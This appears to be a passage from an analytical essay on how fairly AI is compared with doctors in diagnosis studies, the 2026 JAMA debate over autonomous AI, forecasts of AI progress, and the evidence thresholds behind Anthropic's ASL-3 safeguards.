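The cases in the study by Rao and colleagues are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would have favored AI. Turning on reasoning may not help much. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, most reasoning models diagnosed slightly better than general-purpose ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with only 47 cases, that study could easily have missed a gap of ten points.

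Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced. The 21 models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but also Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. Claims about what AI can't do shouldn't rest on an average across all 21.

Errors in the reference standard can also lower AI scores, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. When doctors set the standard, their errors can also favour other doctors. Suppose a panel of doctors writes the answers to 100 cases and gets 10 of them wrong. An AI that diagnoses all 100 correctly will score 90. Another doctor, with similar training to the panel's, gets 85 of the other 90 cases right. On the 10 faulty cases, this doctor makes the same mistake as the panel in eight and diagnoses two correctly. The doctor is right 87 times but scores 93, so appears to beat a perfect system. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by checking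 diagnoses against what later happens to patients, but many conditions never produce such a clear answer.

### Fair conditions for people and machines

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does in a test. Babies evidently know something about gravity, because they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float without support, but they are clumsy and drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall.

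Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose a different version of the task for each. In one example, image-recognition networks had labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The labels looked absurd, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list. When researchers made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

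Fair testing can also confirm that a machine is worse. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone considered whether unequal conditions could explain the failure and concluded that the difference was probably real. Those networks are much less capable than current systems, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

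The distinction matters less to a hospital than to a psychologist, because patients depend on a system's performance. The study by Rao and colleagues tested roughly the right product for a hospital that plans to save money by running a model without reasoning or web search, but a weaker product than a hospital would use if it planned to run both. The same objection applies to tests that restrict people, such as Microsoft's first benchmark, which barred doctors from looking things up.

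### AI alone, doctors alone, or both

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to soon outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI. They think it will be ready by 2030 in some workflows, perhaps many.

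Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises evidence favouring AI. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. In a randomised trial, real patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

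The claim about teams relies heavily on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than AI alone when the AI was better.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. A doctor who checks an AI's answers corrects some errors but also overrules some correct answers. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, then the doctor improves the results only if

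(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*.

For a doctor who catches half of the AI's errors, the limits are:

| AI's accuracy | Correct answers the doctor can spoil before making results worse |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 8 |
| 99% | About 1 in 200 |
| 99.9% | About 1 in 2,000 |

Emanuel makes the same argument in words in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), using the 99.9% figure as a hypothetical. Nobody has shown that any system is that accurate with ordinary patients.

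The calculation also counts all errors equally. A doctor who prevents one death but introduces ten harmless errors lowers accuracy and is still well worth having. Doctors also don't have to check everything. In the Swedish mammography trial, the AI selected which images needed two radiologists, and this approach found more cancers than usual screening. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't refute the essay, but it shows that results depend on how people and AI divide the work.

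### Two replies

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies in the essay were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted its conclusion. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), relaying a Wired report, gives his example of a British trial in which people who used chatbots for medical advice did no better than the control group.

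This is a good example because "autonomous" AI still involves a person. Without the doctor, the patient has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to follow the advice, and both steps went badly in the trial. However, the trial used models from 2024. Emanuel replied to critics that the essay forecasts the situation four years from now, when AI will be much more advanced. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it doesn't support the essay's other claim, that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors, because that requires evidence about current AI.

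Whyte's other arguments are weaker. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people wouldn't, but their reluctance isn't evidence about who would treat them better. He also says that medicine involves more than a diagnostic test. That is true, and the essay partly allows for it by limiting its claim to five cognitive tasks.

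Ranji raises a more serious problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Most studies in favour of AI measure processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, and hospitals have learned from decades of measuring processes that a better score doesn't always mean healthier patients. Ranji cites the 2026 Kenyan trial, in which AI improved records of diagnoses and treatment plans but "did not affect" treatment failure.

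That wording is too strong, because the trial's confidence interval included both a large benefit and no benefit. In addition, the trial tested clinicians using AI, so it provides little evidence about AI alone.

The two sides partly agree on the evidence. When the cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, Emanuel agreed that only a few had taken place in real clinics. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. He adds that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, so ordinary care lacks a human baseline, as do many AI studies.

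Both sides have interests at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, while the AMA represents doctors. These interests are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

### When progress outruns trials

Emanuel's answer to Whyte depends on AI continuing to improve quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports that expectation by comparing 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

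| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

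Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests and still underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Even the specialists' forecast for mathematics, which was 2054 in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people, was wrong by almost three decades.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for a test of simple computer tasks, where forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%, and for a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the economy or employment by now.

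Test scores and mathematical proofs improved faster than people expected, but effects that also depend on institutions and habits did not. Todd's evidence is therefore a good reason to expect much better medical models by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect healthier patients by then, because that also requires hospitals to use the models well.

Because AI models improve quickly, disappointing trials go out of date faster than encouraging ones. If an older model helped patients, a newer one that is at least as accurate will probably help too, provided people use it in the same way, but a newer model might also help where an older one didn't. The exception is when a trial failed because of something a better model wouldn't fix, such as staff ignoring alerts.

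Regulators could also gather evidence while AI systems are in use. According to Axios, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper in August that considered assessing generative AI devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses physicians. Doctors pass exams, but they also spend years under supervision, gaining responsibility as they prove themselves. Supervision seems the more useful model for AI, because an exam score poorly predicts how a system will perform with patients. A hospital could, for example, let an AI adjust insulin doses under a doctor's review and reduce the review only if the records justify it.

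### How much proof a decision needs

The amount of evidence a decision needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a probability *p* that an AI system is better than its current care. Patients gain *B* if it is and lose *H* if it isn't. Using the system makes sense, on average, if

*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If the possible harm from an AI system is four times the possible gain, a hospital should be at least 80% sure that the system works before using it. In a remote clinic with no doctor, a faulty system may do less harm compared with what patients have now. If the possible harm there is only half the possible gain, it is enough for the clinic to be more than 33% sure.

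A developer deciding whether to protect a model against misuse has a different calculation. It pays the cost of the safeguards, *C*, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards prevent harm *L*. They are worthwhile if

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, prevention is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1%. So someone who put both probabilities at 50% could reasonably keep the AI out of the first hospital and also turn on the developer's safeguards.

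Anthropic made a decision of the second kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy called for stricter safeguards on models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

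The policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic explained that the stricter standard also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. The safeguards had fairly minor drawbacks. They needed a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions, and Anthropic could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

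Later evidence didn't settle whether the safeguards had been needed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI greatly improved novices' answers on computer-based tasks, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise to confirm or exclude a useful benefit. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish.

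Anthropic acknowledges that acting on weak evidence had a drawback. A company can take precautions by itself, but its uncertainty gives other companies and governments little reason to join in. This matters more as safeguards become more expensive, because a higher *C* in the formula requires a higher *p*, and Anthropic thinks a single company may be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. Better evidence is therefore more valuable at the next threshold than it was at this one.

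Independent checks would help with that. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes procedures for external review.

### What remains in dispute

Anthropic's decision doesn't conflict with the lessons of the medical reviews, because the company acted without claiming that its model had the dangerous ability. It can be reasonable to act on evidence too weak to support such a claim. Similarly, a health system can prepare for autonomous AI before anyone has shown that it works, without claiming that it does.

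The medical lessons also hold despite weak elicitation and rapid progress. Both are reasons to demand the same care from sceptics, so a claim that AI can't do something also needs a fair human baseline, current models and enough cases.

The factual part of the JAMA dispute is whether AI alone would do better than a doctor with AI in an ordinary clinic. A trial could test this by assigning patients to doctors, to doctors with AI, or to AI alone, and tracking their health. It could begin with low-risk tasks, but someone would first have to decide who is liable for the AI's mistakes. Prasad, a doctor, finds the essay's thesis entirely possible but sees little value in arguing over forecasts that don't help with tomorrow's patients. That seems too dismissive, since someone who starts medical school in 2026 will probably still be in training in 2030, and the school has to decide now what to teach.

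Even a perfect trial would leave other disagreements unresolved. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will eventually make sense of messy, real-world cases, but thinks Emanuel and his co-authors neglect what doctors provide beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. A law could instead hold a hospital or developer responsible for the outcome, but measuring AI's accuracy cannot show who should be responsible.
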